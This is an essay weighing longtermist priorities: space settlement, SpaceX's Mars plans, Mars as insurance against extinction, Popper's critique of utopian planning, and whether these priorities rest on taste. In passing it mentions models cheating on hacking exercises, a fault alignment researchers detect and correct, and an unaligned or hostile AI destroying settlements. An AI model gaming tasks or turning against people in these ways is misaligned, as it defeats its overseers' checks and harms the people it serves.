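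Bostrom concludes that utilitarians should care more about safety, by which he means "the probability that colonization will eventually occur", than about speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could bring settlement forward by decades at most. If a settled future would last a billion years, raising the chance of reaching it by one percentage point is worth 1% of that, or as much as starting ten million years earlier. A donor who followed this advice would fund work on AI and pandemics long before funding rockets.

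Toby Ord is also unenthusiastic about settlement as a project. In *The Precipice* he calls it inspirational and perhaps necessary for humanity to achieve its potential, but denies that it would make humanity safe. MacAskill is more enthusiastic. Tabas, in *[To] the last [be] human*, a critique of the moral case for space, quotes him as writing that the future could be "literally astronomical in scale". MacAskill adds the condition that the society that spreads should be a flourishing one.

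The practical advice on space settlement is mostly about rules for governing it. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that grew out of effective altruism, rates space governance as only "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities. It estimates in *Space governance* that fewer than five people research the subject from a longtermist point of view. The hope is that early decisions about property and weapons will last, as the American constitution did while the country's population grew more than a hundredfold. In a faster scenario, people launch small probes that copy themselves and settle much of the reachable universe under whatever values their makers chose. 80,000 Hours calls this case very speculative, and it is, in that nobody can test it in time.

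Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, works on similar questions. *How to make the future better* considers agreements that would take effect only when some condition is met, such as the space economy reaching 1% of the size of Earth's. A Forethought podcast discusses what the first country to industrialise the solar system would gain, including scarce orbital slots, and how these gains might shape a bargain between the United States and China. People who want space settlement delayed for centuries could also support this work.

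A few people in the movement argue for settlement itself. *Security Among The Stars*, an essay from a 2022 research fellowship on existential risk, contends that settling space could make extinction less likely at a manageable cost, "but only if we do it right". The people trying to build settlements, though, are mainly the owners of rocket companies. Jeff Bezos, who founded Blue Origin, argues that growing energy use will exhaust what Earth can supply, while the solar system could support a trillion people. Elon Musk argues that settlement would help humanity survive.

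### Musk's plan and SpaceX's prospectus

In a 2017 passage that Tabas quotes, Musk wrote that humanity can either stay on Earth until some eventual extinction event or become a "multi-planetary species", though he added that he had no immediate doomsday prophecy. SpaceX repeated the argument when it sold shares to the public. In its *S-1/A*, the preliminary prospectus of June 2026, the company promises "species-level redundancy" and says it does not want humans to share the dinosaurs' fate. The sale raised about $85.7 billion, according to SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies Corp. Announces Closing of Initial Public Offering* (2026).

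American law requires companies that sell shares to disclose what could go wrong. In its prospectus, SpaceX admits that taking people to the Moon and Mars involves "unproven technologies or technologies that do not exist". It lists passenger transport to Mars among industries that do not exist today, and warns that some of its timelines may be impossible to determine.

SpaceX's investors seem to be putting their money mostly into AI, and they could do very well even if nobody ever lived on Mars. The company acquired Musk's AI business, xAI, in early 2026. It values its potential markets at $28.5 trillion, of which AI accounts for $26.5 trillion and space for $370 billion. In the first three months of 2026, its capital spending was $7.7 billion on AI and about $1.1 billion on space. It spent a further $930 million developing Starship, the reusable rocket meant to reach Mars.

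Musk's pay depends partly on Mars. In January 2026 the board granted him a billion shares, worth $135 billion at the offering price. He keeps them only if the company reaches a series of market values and Mars has a permanent colony of at least a million people. This holds him less strictly accountable for a distant promise than it looks. The company already lets him vote with the shares, although he would control it without them. He also owns nearly 4.8 billion other shares that don't depend on Mars, so he would still be very rich if the colony were never built.

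Outsiders can check the rocket's progress. In 2025 Musk gave only even odds that an uncrewed Starship would leave for Mars at the end of 2026, because SpaceX still had to work out how to refuel ships in orbit (FOX 13 News' *Elon Musk unveils SpaceX's latest plans for colonizing Mars*). People might land on Mars in the early 2030s. Musk has since made building a "self-growing city" on the Moon a higher priority than Mars, and thinks it could be done within a decade (Scientific American's *Elon Musk says SpaceX will prioritize a city on the moon*).

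Starship first reached orbit on 28 September 2026 and released a batch of satellites, but SpaceX ended the flight early for safety (Scripps News, *SpaceX's supersized Starship launches into orbit for the first time*, 2026). On the next flight, on 13 November, the booster exploded on splashdown while the ship flew on, and SpaceX said the ship was on track to land in Texas the following day (Barker, *SpaceX Starship on track to land at Texas base*, 2026). Jones (*SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, 2026) reports that Starship "still has major capabilities to demonstrate" before it can carry out the Moon and Mars missions. A departure for Mars by the end of December now looks almost impossible.

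### What a settlement would need

The best evidence is about transport. 80,000 Hours puts the cost of sending a kilogram into space at roughly $50,000 on NASA's Space Shuttle and under $1,500 on SpaceX's Falcon Heavy. SpaceX hopes to reduce this to about $10.

Refuelling is harder. Starship burns most of its propellant reaching orbit, so tankers have to refill it before it can go further. In 2024 SpaceX moved some liquid oxygen between two tanks inside one ship, but when Aerospace America's *A Closer Look at SpaceX's Mars Plan* appeared, nobody had attempted a large transfer between two spacecraft. The propellant is so cold that some of it boils away when it touches warmer pipes, and engineers have little flight data on how much. Dinner (2026) reports in *Do we know how many Starship launches SpaceX will need* that the number of refuelling flights for a single Moon landing is still unknown,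 and that the lander would have to refuel in two different orbits.

Moving a million people to Mars would take 10,000 flights if each ship carried a hundred. Earth and Mars line up about every 26 months, which gives 23 opportunities in fifty years. More than 430 passenger ships would have to leave each time, along with their tankers and the cargo. This is physically possible, but it is far more than two flights to orbit.

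People would then have to live on Mars, where the air is about 1% as dense as Earth's, the surface gets around 50 times as much radiation, and the soil is toxic. Gottlieb, in *Space Colonization and Existential Risk*, still thinks it the best site in the solar system. A Martian day lasts just over 24 hours, summer afternoons at the equator can reach 21°C, and there is plenty of ice. The Moon has almost no atmosphere, and its day lasts about 28 Earth days. On this comparison, SpaceX now prioritizes the worse place to live, though help from Earth could reach the Moon in days.

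Settlers could shelter from radiation by burying their houses, but they couldn't change Mars's gravity, which is 38% of Earth's. Kelly and Zach Weinersmith, a biologist and a cartoonist, stress in *A City on Mars* (2023) that nobody knows whether people can conceive, carry and raise healthy children under such conditions. The astronaut Scott Kelly spent a year in orbit while his twin brother stayed on the ground for comparison. Tabas reports that Christopher Mason, one of the scientists who studied the twins, concluded that travellers to Mars would need protections engineered into their own bodies. One man's year in orbit is weak evidence for that conclusion, and even weaker evidence about whether children could grow up healthy on Mars.

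A town on Mars would also need to recycle its air, water and food almost perfectly. In the most ambitious test, eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a glass complex in Arizona, in 1991. Oxygen fell so low that the organisers had to pump more in. Someone who wanted a settlement could learn a great deal by funding more sealed habitats on Earth, where the occupants can leave if something fails. How well these habitats worked would be a good proxy measure of progress, and they would cost far less than a trip to Mars.

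To survive without supplies from Earth, a town on Mars would have to make everything it needs, including medicines, pumps and computer chips. The astrophysicist and journalist Adam Becker, in *More Everything Forever* (2025), doubts that even a million people could run such an economy. 80,000 Hours mentions a more hopeful plan by the engineer Robert Zubrin to eventually give Mars a breathable atmosphere. Neither view has come close to being tested, and a test may be a century away.

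The enormous numbers in longtermist arithmetic depend on travel between stars. *Eternity in Six Hours* (2013), by Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, gives an optimistic calculation in which machines take Mercury apart and turn it into solar collectors around the Sun. A few hours of the captured energy would be enough to launch self-copying probes towards every galaxy within reach. The calculation is a good reason to doubt that energy makes such expansion impossible. But it assumes machines that can build copies of themselves from raw rock after millions of years in flight, and nobody knows how to make one. Voyager 1, launched in 1977, would need more than 70,000 years to cover the distance to the nearest star.

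So "speculative" means something different at each stage. SpaceX could resolve the doubts about refuelling within a year or two, and researchers could study animals breeding in low gravity within a couple of decades, but nobody alive today will find out whether people can settle another galaxy.

### Mars as insurance

A second settlement protects humanity only from disasters that don't strike both places. Suppose that in each century, every settlement, including Earth, has an independent 5% chance of being wiped out, and a disaster that kills everyone everywhere has a 10% chance of occurring. With Earth alone, the chance of extinction that century is 14.5%. A second settlement cuts it to 10.2%, and eight more cut it to about 10%. Further settlements can't bring it below 10%.

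In *The Precipice*, Ord accepts that a growing number of settlements would make humanity very safe if the dangers to each were independent, but says many are not. War, disease and tyranny can spread between planets, and he thinks an unaligned AI that destroyed one settlement would probably destroy them all. Tabas quotes only the half of the passage that favours settlement and presents Ord as a supporter of Musk's argument.

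Ord's own estimates for the next hundred years give an idea of how much a settlement might help.

| Danger | Ord's estimate of an existential catastrophe | Would a self-sufficient Mars escape it? |
|---|---|---|
| Asteroid or comet | 1 in 1,000,000 | Yes |
| Supervolcano | 1 in 10,000 | Yes |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | Yes |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Yes, unless the war reached Mars |
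| Engineered pandemic | 1 in 30 | Perhaps |
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Probably not, according to Ord |

A Mars settlement would certainly help with asteroids, volcanoes, environmental disasters and nuclear war, but these are the dangers Ord worries about least. He estimates that together they account for about 0.3 percentage points of a total risk of nearly 17%.

Pandemics are the most important disputed case. Thorstad (2022), in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, doubts that people who could kill everyone on Earth with an engineered disease would be unable to get it to Mars. That doubt is fair for a deliberate attack, but a laboratory could also release a disease by accident, and then a journey of six months or more would be an excellent quarantine.

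*Space settlement and the time of perils*, a critique of Thorstad, also questions whether AI would spread so easily to a space colony. A dangerous program can travel at the speed of light, but someone in the colony has to receive and run it, and they could refuse. This is hard to picture in practice, since colonists who depend on machines for air would want software updates from Earth, and a hostile AI with access to rockets could reach them without their consent. SpaceX is also an odd company to rely on for this protection, since it spends far more on AI than on space and its Grok 4.7 did badly on Gray Swan's tests.

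80,000 Hours also notes that space settlements become useful for recovering from a catastrophe on Earth roughly when they can sustain themselves. Before that, losing Earth would kill the settlers too, once their spare parts ran out. Musk estimated in 2017 that a self-sustaining city would take forty to a hundred years from the first ship.

If Mars became self-sufficient eighty years from now, it would cover only the last fifth of Ord's century, so the 0.3 points would shrink to about 0.06. Greaves and MacAskill guess that $1 billion of safety work would prevent at least 1% of AI catastrophes. On Ord's figure for AI, that would reduce the risk by 0.1 points, more than the city would. Even if Mars also protected humanity from every engineered pandemic, it would reduce risk this century by about as much as $7 billion of AI safety work. A city of a million people would be the better buy only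 if the 1% guess were far too high.

### Bunkers, blankets and pyramids

Refuges on Earth compete more directly with space settlement. The philosopher Ian Stoner, whom Gottlieb tries to answer, jokes that the asteroid killed the dinosaurs because they lacked blankets. Becker similarly argues that Earth after the impact was still a far better place to live than Mars. Some mammals survived the impact without equipment, but none would last a minute unprotected on Mars.

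Almost anything that would keep people alive on Mars would also work in a bunker on Earth, where builders have normal gravity, water and cheap transport. A bunker can also fail a test without killing anyone. Gottlieb replies that the fair comparison for a colony is a huge network of shelters stocked for thousands of years, which makes the choice less easy. He also cites Nick Beckstead's doubts about how much refuges would help. He adds that searching for asteroids protects people only from asteroids, whereas a colony's distance from Earth protects it from many threats.

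A space settlement's distance from Earth is an advantage over a bunker in a war or an epidemic, because people in a bunker might open the door too soon. Distance helps much less against an asteroid or a volcanic winter, since survivors in a bunker would only have to wait. Thousands of years of supplies seems more than they would need if the air outside were still breathable.

Gottlieb's main disagreement with Stoner is over whether settling Mars is permissible. Stoner holds that people should not damage an object of scientific interest unless the damage threatens none of its value and they have no adequate alternative, and he thinks a colony would harm Mars irreversibly. Gottlieb imagines a newly found pyramid containing an elixir that is the best hope of curing cancer. He argues that if people may destroy the pyramid to get the elixir, they may surely disturb Mars to save humanity. He extends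 the argument to a pyramid that holds only one ingredient of the cure, because Mars might be a fuel stop on the way to a better refuge.

The analogy works if Mars is the best hope of survival, but that is the point in dispute. If researchers had a promising drug in another laboratory, most people would want them to try it before anyone blew up the pyramid.

Gottlieb also connects projects like this with time discounting, most people's tendency to care less about a benefit the later it comes. At a discount rate of 3% a year, $1 billion of benefit in 200 years is worth only about $2.7 million today. Longtermists reject such discounting of other people's welfare, but a settlement needs money from generations of taxpayers and investors who may disagree. If one generation stopped sending supplies before the colony could support itself, the settlers would die, whereas an alignment project would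 still leave behind some useful papers even if it lost its funding after ten years.

### Could expansion make things worse?

The political scientist Daniel Deudney argues in *Dark Skies* (2020) that going into space has already made humanity less safe, because ballistic missiles pass through it to reach their targets. He expects settlement to add new dangers. For example, anyone who can push a large asteroid away from Earth might also be able to push one towards it. He would put off settlement in favour of arms control and work that helps people on Earth.

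This argument has some force because the natural risk of a very large asteroid hitting Earth in the next hundred years is only about 1 in 150 million. If a deflection system created even a 1 in 100 million chance that someone would use it to steer such an asteroid into Earth over that period, it would add more danger than it could remove. Steering an asteroid that size would be extremely difficult, so the chance of misuse may be much lower, but a mature space economy would make it easier.

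Space also poses nearer-term dangers. 80,000 Hours warns that several countries are developing anti-satellite weapons. Militaries use satellites to detect missile launches, so a country that suddenly lost its satellites might think it was under attack and respond with nuclear weapons.

In a 2018 article, Émile Torres argues that people who spread through space would eventually evolve into many species with different religions and politics, and that no government could keep order across such distances. Each civilisation would have reason to fear the others and might strike first. Torres borrows the idea of a permanent state of war from the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, and thinks the likely result would be vast suffering.

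The astronomer Milan Ćirković replies in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* that Torres treats very different kinds of expansion as one. A message takes minutes to reach Mars and hours to reach the outer planets, so the solar system would be easier to govern than many ancient empires were. Delays of thousands of years arise only across the galaxy. This is a good answer where a town on Mars is concerned, but it also weakens the case for Mars as insurance, because a town close enough to govern could also be attacked.

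Ćirković mocks Torres's suggestion that future civilisations might destroy whole galaxies. He calculates that scattering the Milky Way's stars would require converting more than 3,000 suns entirely into energy and would take at least ten million years. But Torres's argument doesn't depend on such a weapon, since a redirected asteroid would be enough to make a neighbouring planet afraid.

He also argues that people who had replaced their biology with machinery would leave aggression behind, since aggression comes from natural selection. But a few pages later, to explain why pointless goals would die out, he imagines a civilisation devoted to building spaceships that defeats one devoted to making paperclips and then fills the universe with its own values. This process is also natural selection, and it favours whoever expands fastest.

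Ćirković's case is stronger over the very long run, because Earth will become uninhabitable in about a billion years and bunkers won't protect people then. He also claims that natural disasters would end humanity after a minuscule fraction of that time, but he puts the risk of extinction by asteroid at about 1 in 100 million a year, which implies an average wait of 100 million years. If we have that long, Bostrom's advice to put safety before speed fits the evidence much better than Musk's urgency.

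### The Repugnant Conclusion

Tabas objects to the goal itself. The philosopher Derek Parfit noticed that anyone who ranks outcomes by total welfare must accept what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a vast population of barely good lives can be better than a smaller, happier one. If ten billion people each have a welfare of 100, the total is one trillion. If ten trillion people each have a welfare of 0.2, the total is two trillion, so the larger population is better by this measure.

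Tabas accuses MacAskill and others of embracing this conclusion, and quotes MacAskill's remark that it "is not quite so repugnant as it first seems". Tabas also claims that the numbers are so large that the case for space settlement would hold even if everyone in the future had the worst life imaginable. This is mistaken, because the total view counts a life worse than nothing as a loss, so filling the galaxy with miserable people would be one of the worst things anyone could do.

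Tabas also takes much of his bleak picture from writers other than MacAskill. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects swarms of microscopic robots to carry human minds through space, and Tabas treats this as the future that MacAskill's argument recommends. MacAskill's condition about flourishing suggests that it is not. Someone could reject the Repugnant Conclusion and still think that a galaxy full of flourishing people would be better than one inhabited planet.

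Tabas also suggests that a civilisation, like a person, may need the prospect of an end for its life to have meaning. Even if that is true of a person, it isn't obviously true of a civilisation. People now find plenty of meaning in their lives without expecting humanity to end by a certain date.

Tabas is right, though, to make the narrower demand that advocates of expansion justify it by the quality of life it would give to a limited number of mortal people. If only total welfare matters, halving everyone's welfare is an improvement whenever it triples the population, and the first generations of settlers could be asked to endure almost anything. An underground town on Mars would probably fail Tabas's test for a long time. Adult volunteers would have chosen to live there, but their children would not have, and might have no way to leave.

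## Are these priorities a matter of taste?

Tabas's demand that settlers have lives worth living is a claim about what people should want, which rocket tests cannot settle. Some critics suspect that longtermists have not settled it either, and that their preference for a vast future over a modest one is a matter of taste.

The suspicion that these priorities are a matter of taste may be psychological, logical or political. The psychological version is that a love of grandeur attracts people to these causes, whatever reasons they give. The logical version is that the case for these causes fails without an aesthetic premise, such as that a long human story is finer than a short one. The political version is that longtermists treat society as material for a work of art. One version can be true without the others. Someone who loves rockets can still have a sound argument for building them, and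 a planner with no feeling for beauty can still force a country to fit a design. The political charge has the most developed theory behind it, which comes from the philosopher Karl Popper.

### Society as a work of art

Popper distinguishes two ways of improving society in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). Utopian engineers believe that nobody can act rationally without an aim, so reformers must first agree on the ideal society and then judge every measure by whether it leads there. Piecemeal engineers look for the worst evils people now suffer and try to remove them, usually by changing one institution at a time. They may hope for a perfect society, but they can act without agreeing on one.

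Popper thought only piecemeal reform can be tested. Suppose a government introduces unemployment insurance. The courts, schools and markets carry on as before, so if hardship falls, the insurance is a likely cause. Unemployed people can say whether they are better off, and if the scheme fails, the government can amend it at modest cost. A government that replaces its courts, schools and markets all at once can't tell which change caused which effect.

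Rebuilding a society also upsets so many people that utopian engineers have to ignore complaints, including reasonable ones. The work takes longer than a lifetime, and their successors may want a different society. Popper adds that if the ideal is distant enough, it becomes hard to say whether a given step led towards or away from it. He also warns that waiting for the right conditions to build utopia can become an excuse for "continually postponing action", which is close to the modern complaint about longtermism.

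Popper argues that mechanical engineers can design whole factories in advance because earlier engineers made small mistakes and corrected them. He thinks a utopian can't appeal to their example, because nobody has that kind of experience with whole societies. Popper also defends small experiments against the objection that they are unrealistic. He agrees that socialism in one village reveals little about socialism in a country, but points out that a new tax or a new kind of insurance is a small experiment within ordinary society.

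Popper thinks the taste for sweeping change comes partly from what he calls aestheticism, the wish for a world free of all ugliness, not just a somewhat better one. His main example is Plato, whose philosopher-rulers paint the ideal city on a clean canvas. To clean it, they send everyone over the age of ten out of the city and raise the remaining children themselves. Popper objects that human lives are not "the means for satisfying an artist's desire for self-expression". He also thinks the picture is confused, because the painter would wipe away his own standards and the institutions that keep him alive.

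Two years later, in his lecture *Utopia and Violence*, Popper applied this to future people. He held that no generation may be sacrificed for later ones, and that promising great happiness, or happiness for many people, does not strengthen the case for doing so. Anyone who accepts that case, he said, would have to sacrifice each future period in turn for the one after it.

The regress is a fair challenge to anyone who relies on large numbers alone. If humanity lasts a million years, people in the year 400,000 will still have far more future ahead of them than present, and by the same arithmetic they should put the future first. Greaves and MacAskill can answer this because they make their claim only about the world as it is. If society had already funded the most effective ways of reducing risk, the present might take priority. But that depends on how quickly the returns on further spending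 fall, which nobody has measured.

### Is preventing a catastrophe utopian?

Popper opposed redesigning society as a whole, but he did not object to ambitious goals as such. He noted that states had once seemed unable to suppress crime within their borders and had then done so. He thought that preventing war between states, which many people dismissed as utopian, was "not even a very difficult problem". His rule was to fight concrete evils rather than pursue abstract goods. On its face, preventing extinction fits this rule, since it aims to avoid an evil and does not prescribe a design for society.

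Extinction isn't concrete in quite Popper's sense, though. He thought people could agree about poverty or disease because those who suffer from them can describe them to everyone else, and nobody can describe extinction from experience. But he opened the same lecture by warning that new weapons might destroy civilisation within a decade, and he recommended an international court and police force to restrain aggressors. He evidently thought people could work against a disaster before it happened.

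Most alignment research fits Popper's piecemeal method well. Researchers find a fault in a model, such as cheating on hacking exercises, change the training or the instructions, and measure the fault again. If the change fails, they can try another. A plan to build a superintelligent system and use it to remove all the other dangers fits much less well, because a handful of people would be changing the whole world at once and could not try again. Anyone relying on such a plan to end the dangerous period is much closer to Plato's painter than someone who tests coding agents is.

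Ord's two-stage strategy, safety first and then reflection, falls between the two because it doesn't specify an ideal society. *Popper's Critique of Utopianism and Defence of Negative Utilitarianism*, an essay on Popper's lecture, argues that this open-ended kind of utopianism escapes much of his criticism because its supporters expect their ideals to change. That seems right about Ord's second stage. But the first stage still needs institutions that keep dangerous technology under control for generations, and their founders would face the problem Popper raised about successors.

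Mars has no inhabitants, so building a new society there forces nobody from their home. But a sealed town on Mars is a bad place for trial and error, since a mistake in the only air supply could kill everyone. Popper's method of trial and error therefore favours starting with sealed habitats on Earth.

His rule has its own difficulties. The essay on his lecture expresses doubt that people agree much more about evils than about ideals, noting that sexual harassment, now a prominent public concern, was once hardly considered a social problem. Piecemeal and utopian planning are also hard to tell apart while events are under way. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he at first regarded at least the early Soviet experiments as piecemeal, although Soviet planning now looks like a model case of utopian planning.

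Extinction poses a more serious difficulty. Popper held that one person's pleasure cannot outweigh another's pain, and that public policy should aim to reduce misery. In 1958 the philosopher R. N. Smart pointed out that a ruler who cared only about reducing suffering and could kill everyone painlessly would have a duty to do it. Popper plainly didn't want that, and he also believed that people have a right to run their own lives. But Smart's example shows that to explain why a painless extinction would be bad, you can't just list the miseries it would cause and have to say that something good would be lost.

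### A love of grandeur

The psychological charge is easiest to make against Elon Musk, because he is open about why space settlement appeals to him. In an interview at the TED conference in 2017, he denied wanting to be anyone's saviour and said, "I'm just trying to think about the future and not be sad." He found a future without people among the stars depressing. This argument is separate from his claim that Mars would be insurance against extinction, so doubts about that claim don't weaken it.

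Inspiration is a benefit to people alive now, so researchers can ask them whether they feel it. The historian Roger Launius (2003) reviewed opinion polls on the Apollo programme and found that through most of the 1960s a majority of Americans did not think it was worth the money. The exception was a poll taken around the first Moon landing. Many people now remember Apollo fondly, which matters, but the polls are a reason not to assume that taxpayers share enthusiasts' excitement about a programme while they are paying for it.

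The economist Robin Hanson offers a more general explanation of why distant futures appeal to people. He relies on construal-level theory, which holds that people picture distant things abstractly and nearby things in detail. For example, people think about love when a wedding is a year away and about finding the right shoes when it is tomorrow. Psychologists apply the theory to distance in space, strangers and unlikely events as well as to time. In a 2008 post reproduced in *Our Thinking*, Hanson infers that when people think about the far future, they will be overconfident, rely on loose theories, expect the main events to happen in space, and take risks for grand symbolic values while neglecting what is feasible. He writes in *Near-Far Summary* that because people are more idealistic about distant things, their ideals favour the distant.

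Hanson thinks the same habit makes people neglect "trillions of quirky future creatures" who will mostly get on with ordinary pleasures. Longtermists accuse everyone else of forgetting those creatures, so what sounds like an unkind portrait of longtermists may not fit them. In another post, Hanson suggests that people average the value of distant things when they should add it up. If so, a sum over 10²⁴ lives is an unnatural way to think about the future, and near and far thinking can't explain the sum's appeal.

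There are also problems with the psychological theory. *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2025) tested its basic prediction on 11,775 people across 78 laboratories. Participants read about everyday actions and chose between an abstract and a concrete description of each. For example, locking a door can be "securing the house" or "putting a key in the lock". The laboratories varied how distant the actions seemed. Effect sizes are in standard deviations, and positive values are in the direction the theory predicts.

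| Kind of distance | Effect in the original study | Effect in the new study |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.92 | 0.08 |
| Space | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Likelihood | No original | 0.03 |
| Social distance | No original | −0.27 |

An effect of 0.92 means that a randomly chosen person from the distant group has about a 74% chance of having thought more abstractly than a randomly chosen person from the near group. With an effect of 0.08, the chance falls to 52%, close to the 50% expected if distance made no difference. The negative result for social distance disappeared when Calderon and colleagues accounted for some descriptions being more pleasant than others.

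Supporters of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*. They object that many participants weren't paying attention or weren't native speakers of the study's language, and that some of the manipulations were weak or confusing. In their own new study, distance in time did make people think more abstractly. The dispute isn't over, but the effect is evidently much harder to produce than the original experiments implied. Even a large effect for events a year away would be weak evidence about how philosophers think about the next million years.

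In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, Torres and Gebru explain these priorities historically. They trace longtermism back through transhumanism, the view that people should use technology to surpass their biological limits, to the eugenics movement of the early twentieth century. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was a leading eugenicist. Another strand in their history is cosmism, a programme of merging with machines and spreading through the universe. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published a manifesto for it in 2010, and the name goes back to Russian thinkers such as Nikolai Fedorov, who hoped that science would resurrect the dead and house them on other planets. Some of the links are individual people, such as Nick Bostrom, who co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, years before anyone used the word "longtermism".

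The genealogy is good evidence that many longtermists met these ideas in a community that already loved them, but it is weaker evidence about where worry about extinction comes from. Jonathan Schell, an American journalist who campaigned against nuclear weapons, argued at length in *The Fate of the Earth* (1982) that extinction would wrong the unborn, and he had no interest in uploading minds. Yudkowsky at first wanted to build superintelligence as soon as possible, and he would have kept that view if he had been following his taste, but he later decided that superintelligence would probably kill everyone.

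### When the origin of a belief matters

People often reach true conclusions for odd reasons. Johannes Kepler's love of geometry led him to claim, wrongly, in 1596 that the spacing of the planets matched a set of nested regular solids. It also helped him discover that planets move in ellipses. He could tell which idea was right because he had Tycho Brahe's careful observations of Mars, and with that evidence nobody needed to consider his motives.

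Where a belief comes from matters when you have to take someone's word for it. Suppose you think there is a 10% chance that some technology is dangerous, and an expert warns you that it is. If she would give the warning 80% of the time when the danger was real and 20% of the time when it wasn't, you should raise your estimate to about 31%. If her love of dramatic stories means she would give the warning 80% of the time either way, you should stay at 10%.

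Torres and Gebru's history has no bearing on published experiments that measure how often Gemini or Claude breaks a rule, since anyone can repeat them. It has some bearing on surveys in which AI researchers guess the probability of extinction, and more on Greaves and MacAskill's guess about how many catastrophes safety work would prevent, because readers have little to go on except the judgement of people who care about the subject. Readers can sensibly give more weight to guesses from people who would have liked a different answer. Taste can bias sceptics too, since someone who finds talk of superintelligence embarrassing has a motive to put the risk at zero.

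Enjoying a grand vision is also different from acting on it. *Technological Utopianism and the Idea of Justice* (Sand, 2024) argues that technological utopias are worth studying because they make readers question what theories of justice take for granted, such as scarcity and death, but Sand warns against endorsing the prophecies that come with them. Popper, who was much more hostile to utopias, allowed that people might feel indebted to an inspiring vision, as long as they didn't think this obliged them to bring it about.

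### Reasons to want humanity to continue

Greaves and MacAskill's calculations count lives and welfare, and they don't need an aesthetic premise. They do assume that adding happy people to the world is good, which many philosophers reject. Some of those philosophers still think extinction would be terrible, but their reasons look more like the ones people give for saving a language or a cathedral.

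The philosopher Johann Frick gives such a reason in *On the Survival of Humanity* (2017). He argues that humanity has final value, meaning that it is valuable for its own sake. People can reason, act morally, and make and understand art and science, and Frick thinks the right response to something with such value is to preserve it. He denies that we have reason to create people for the happiness they would enjoy.

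On this view, the large numbers no longer matter. Someone who values the tiger as a species wants there to be tigers, but needn't think that two million tigers would be twice as good as one million. Similarly, Frick's argument gives us a reason to prevent extinction, but not to increase the number of people. A funder who accepted it could support alignment research, but couldn't claim that every $100 saves a trillion lives. They would have to use judgement to weigh humanity's survival against children's deaths. Frick's argument also lends little support to settling the galaxy, except as a way to survive longer.

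Samuel Scheffler begins with what people already care about. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks readers to imagine that they will live a full life, but that an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after they die. He expects most people to be deeply upset and to lose interest in much of what they do. A researcher looking for a cancer cure that is decades away would have little reason to continue. He expects much the same reaction if nobody dies early but no more children are born. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), he argues that valuing something partly means wanting it to last, and concludes that we have reasons to care about our successors that don't depend on a duty to do as much good as possible.

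These reasons are widely shared if Scheffler is right about how people would react, but they don't obviously extend very far into the future. A novelist may need to believe there will be readers in a hundred years. It's hard to believe she would write differently if she learned that humanity would last 50,000 years instead of a million.

Humanity will die out eventually whatever we do. In *On Becoming Extinct* (2002), James Lenman doubts that the timing matters from an impersonal standpoint outside any particular time. He argues that even if it is good that human beings exist at some point, it doesn't follow that having more of them, over a longer time, would be better. He allows that people living now have reasons of their own to hope that the end doesn't come soon, because they love their children and want their projects to outlive them.

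One reply is that everyone dies eventually, yet we still think it matters whether they die at 30 or at 80. But someone who dies at 30 loses fifty years of life that she wanted, whereas if humanity ends early, the people who would have lived later never exist to lose anything. Counting their absence as a loss requires either the claim that adding happy people is good or a claim like Frick's. Lenman has therefore identified where the longtermist argument needs a value premise that evidence can't supply.

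The psychologists Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked ordinary people about that premise in *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019). Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of people, and one that kills everyone. Most ranked extinction as the worst, but only about a quarter thought the difference between 80% dying and everyone dying was bigger than the difference between no catastrophe and 80% dying. The figure rose to more than three-quarters when the researchers told participants to assume that survivors would go on to a very long and much better future. This suggests that how much worse extinction seems depends heavily on how good a future people imagine, which gives the critics some support. It also shows that people respond to reasons, because losing a longer and better future would be a bigger loss.

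Several defenders of prioritizing human survival accept reasons other than welfare. Derek Parfit wrote in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that two kinds of people would regard extinction as far worse than the death of 99% of humanity. Some care about the sum of happiness, and others about the sciences, the arts and moral progress, whose greatest achievements may lie in the future. In *The Precipice*, Ord appeals to what we owe to past generations who handed down their work, and to the possibility that humans are the only beings in the universe who can understand it. He adds these to the argument from future welfare so that readers who reject one argument may accept another.

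The charge that these priorities are a matter of taste is partly true, but not very damaging by itself. Governments protect rare orchids and pay for museums, and few people call that irrational. The charge becomes damaging when someone presents a preference for cosmic achievement as the result of a neutral calculation, because other people then have no chance to say that they don't share it.

### What each cause has to assume

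Trials can show that bednets prevent deaths, but not that preventing a death in Malawi matters as much as preventing one in Ohio. The case for bednets therefore depends on a value judgment as well as evidence, though the contrast between aesthetic and empirical causes suggests that only AI alignment and space settlement rest on taste.

| | What is good or bad | What has to be true | Weakest point |
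|---|---|---|---|
| Bednets | A child's death is bad wherever it happens | Nets prevent deaths cheaply | Whether the long-run effects are good overall |
| AI alignment | Losing humanity's future would be very bad | AI could cause that loss, and research makes it less likely | How much risk a given sum removes |
| Space settlement | Humanity should last as long, or spread as far, as it can | People can live elsewhere without Earth's help, and starting soon is useful | Both the goal and the means |

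Few people dispute the value premise for bednets, and the evidence is good. A review of trials by Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found that insecticide-treated nets cut child deaths by about 17%. The value questions get harder when a funder has to choose between saving a life and, say, doubling a poor family's income for several years. No trial can settle how to weigh one against the other. But in 2019 the research group IDinsight asked about 2,000 people in poor communities in Kenya and Ghana questions like this, and GiveWell used the answers when it revised its weights. A funder can't survey people in the year 3000 about such trade-offs.

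Nearly everyone also accepts a modest version of the value premise behind alignment research, which is that permanent loss of human control would be very bad. People can accept this without caring about space settlement. The values become controversial when someone argues that alignment should rank above bednets because the future is so large. How much risk alignment funding removes is also in doubt, but that is an empirical question rather than a matter of taste.

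The charge that these priorities are a matter of taste fits space settlement best. Many people who want humanity to survive don't want it to spread into space, and there is little evidence that a settlement could support itself.

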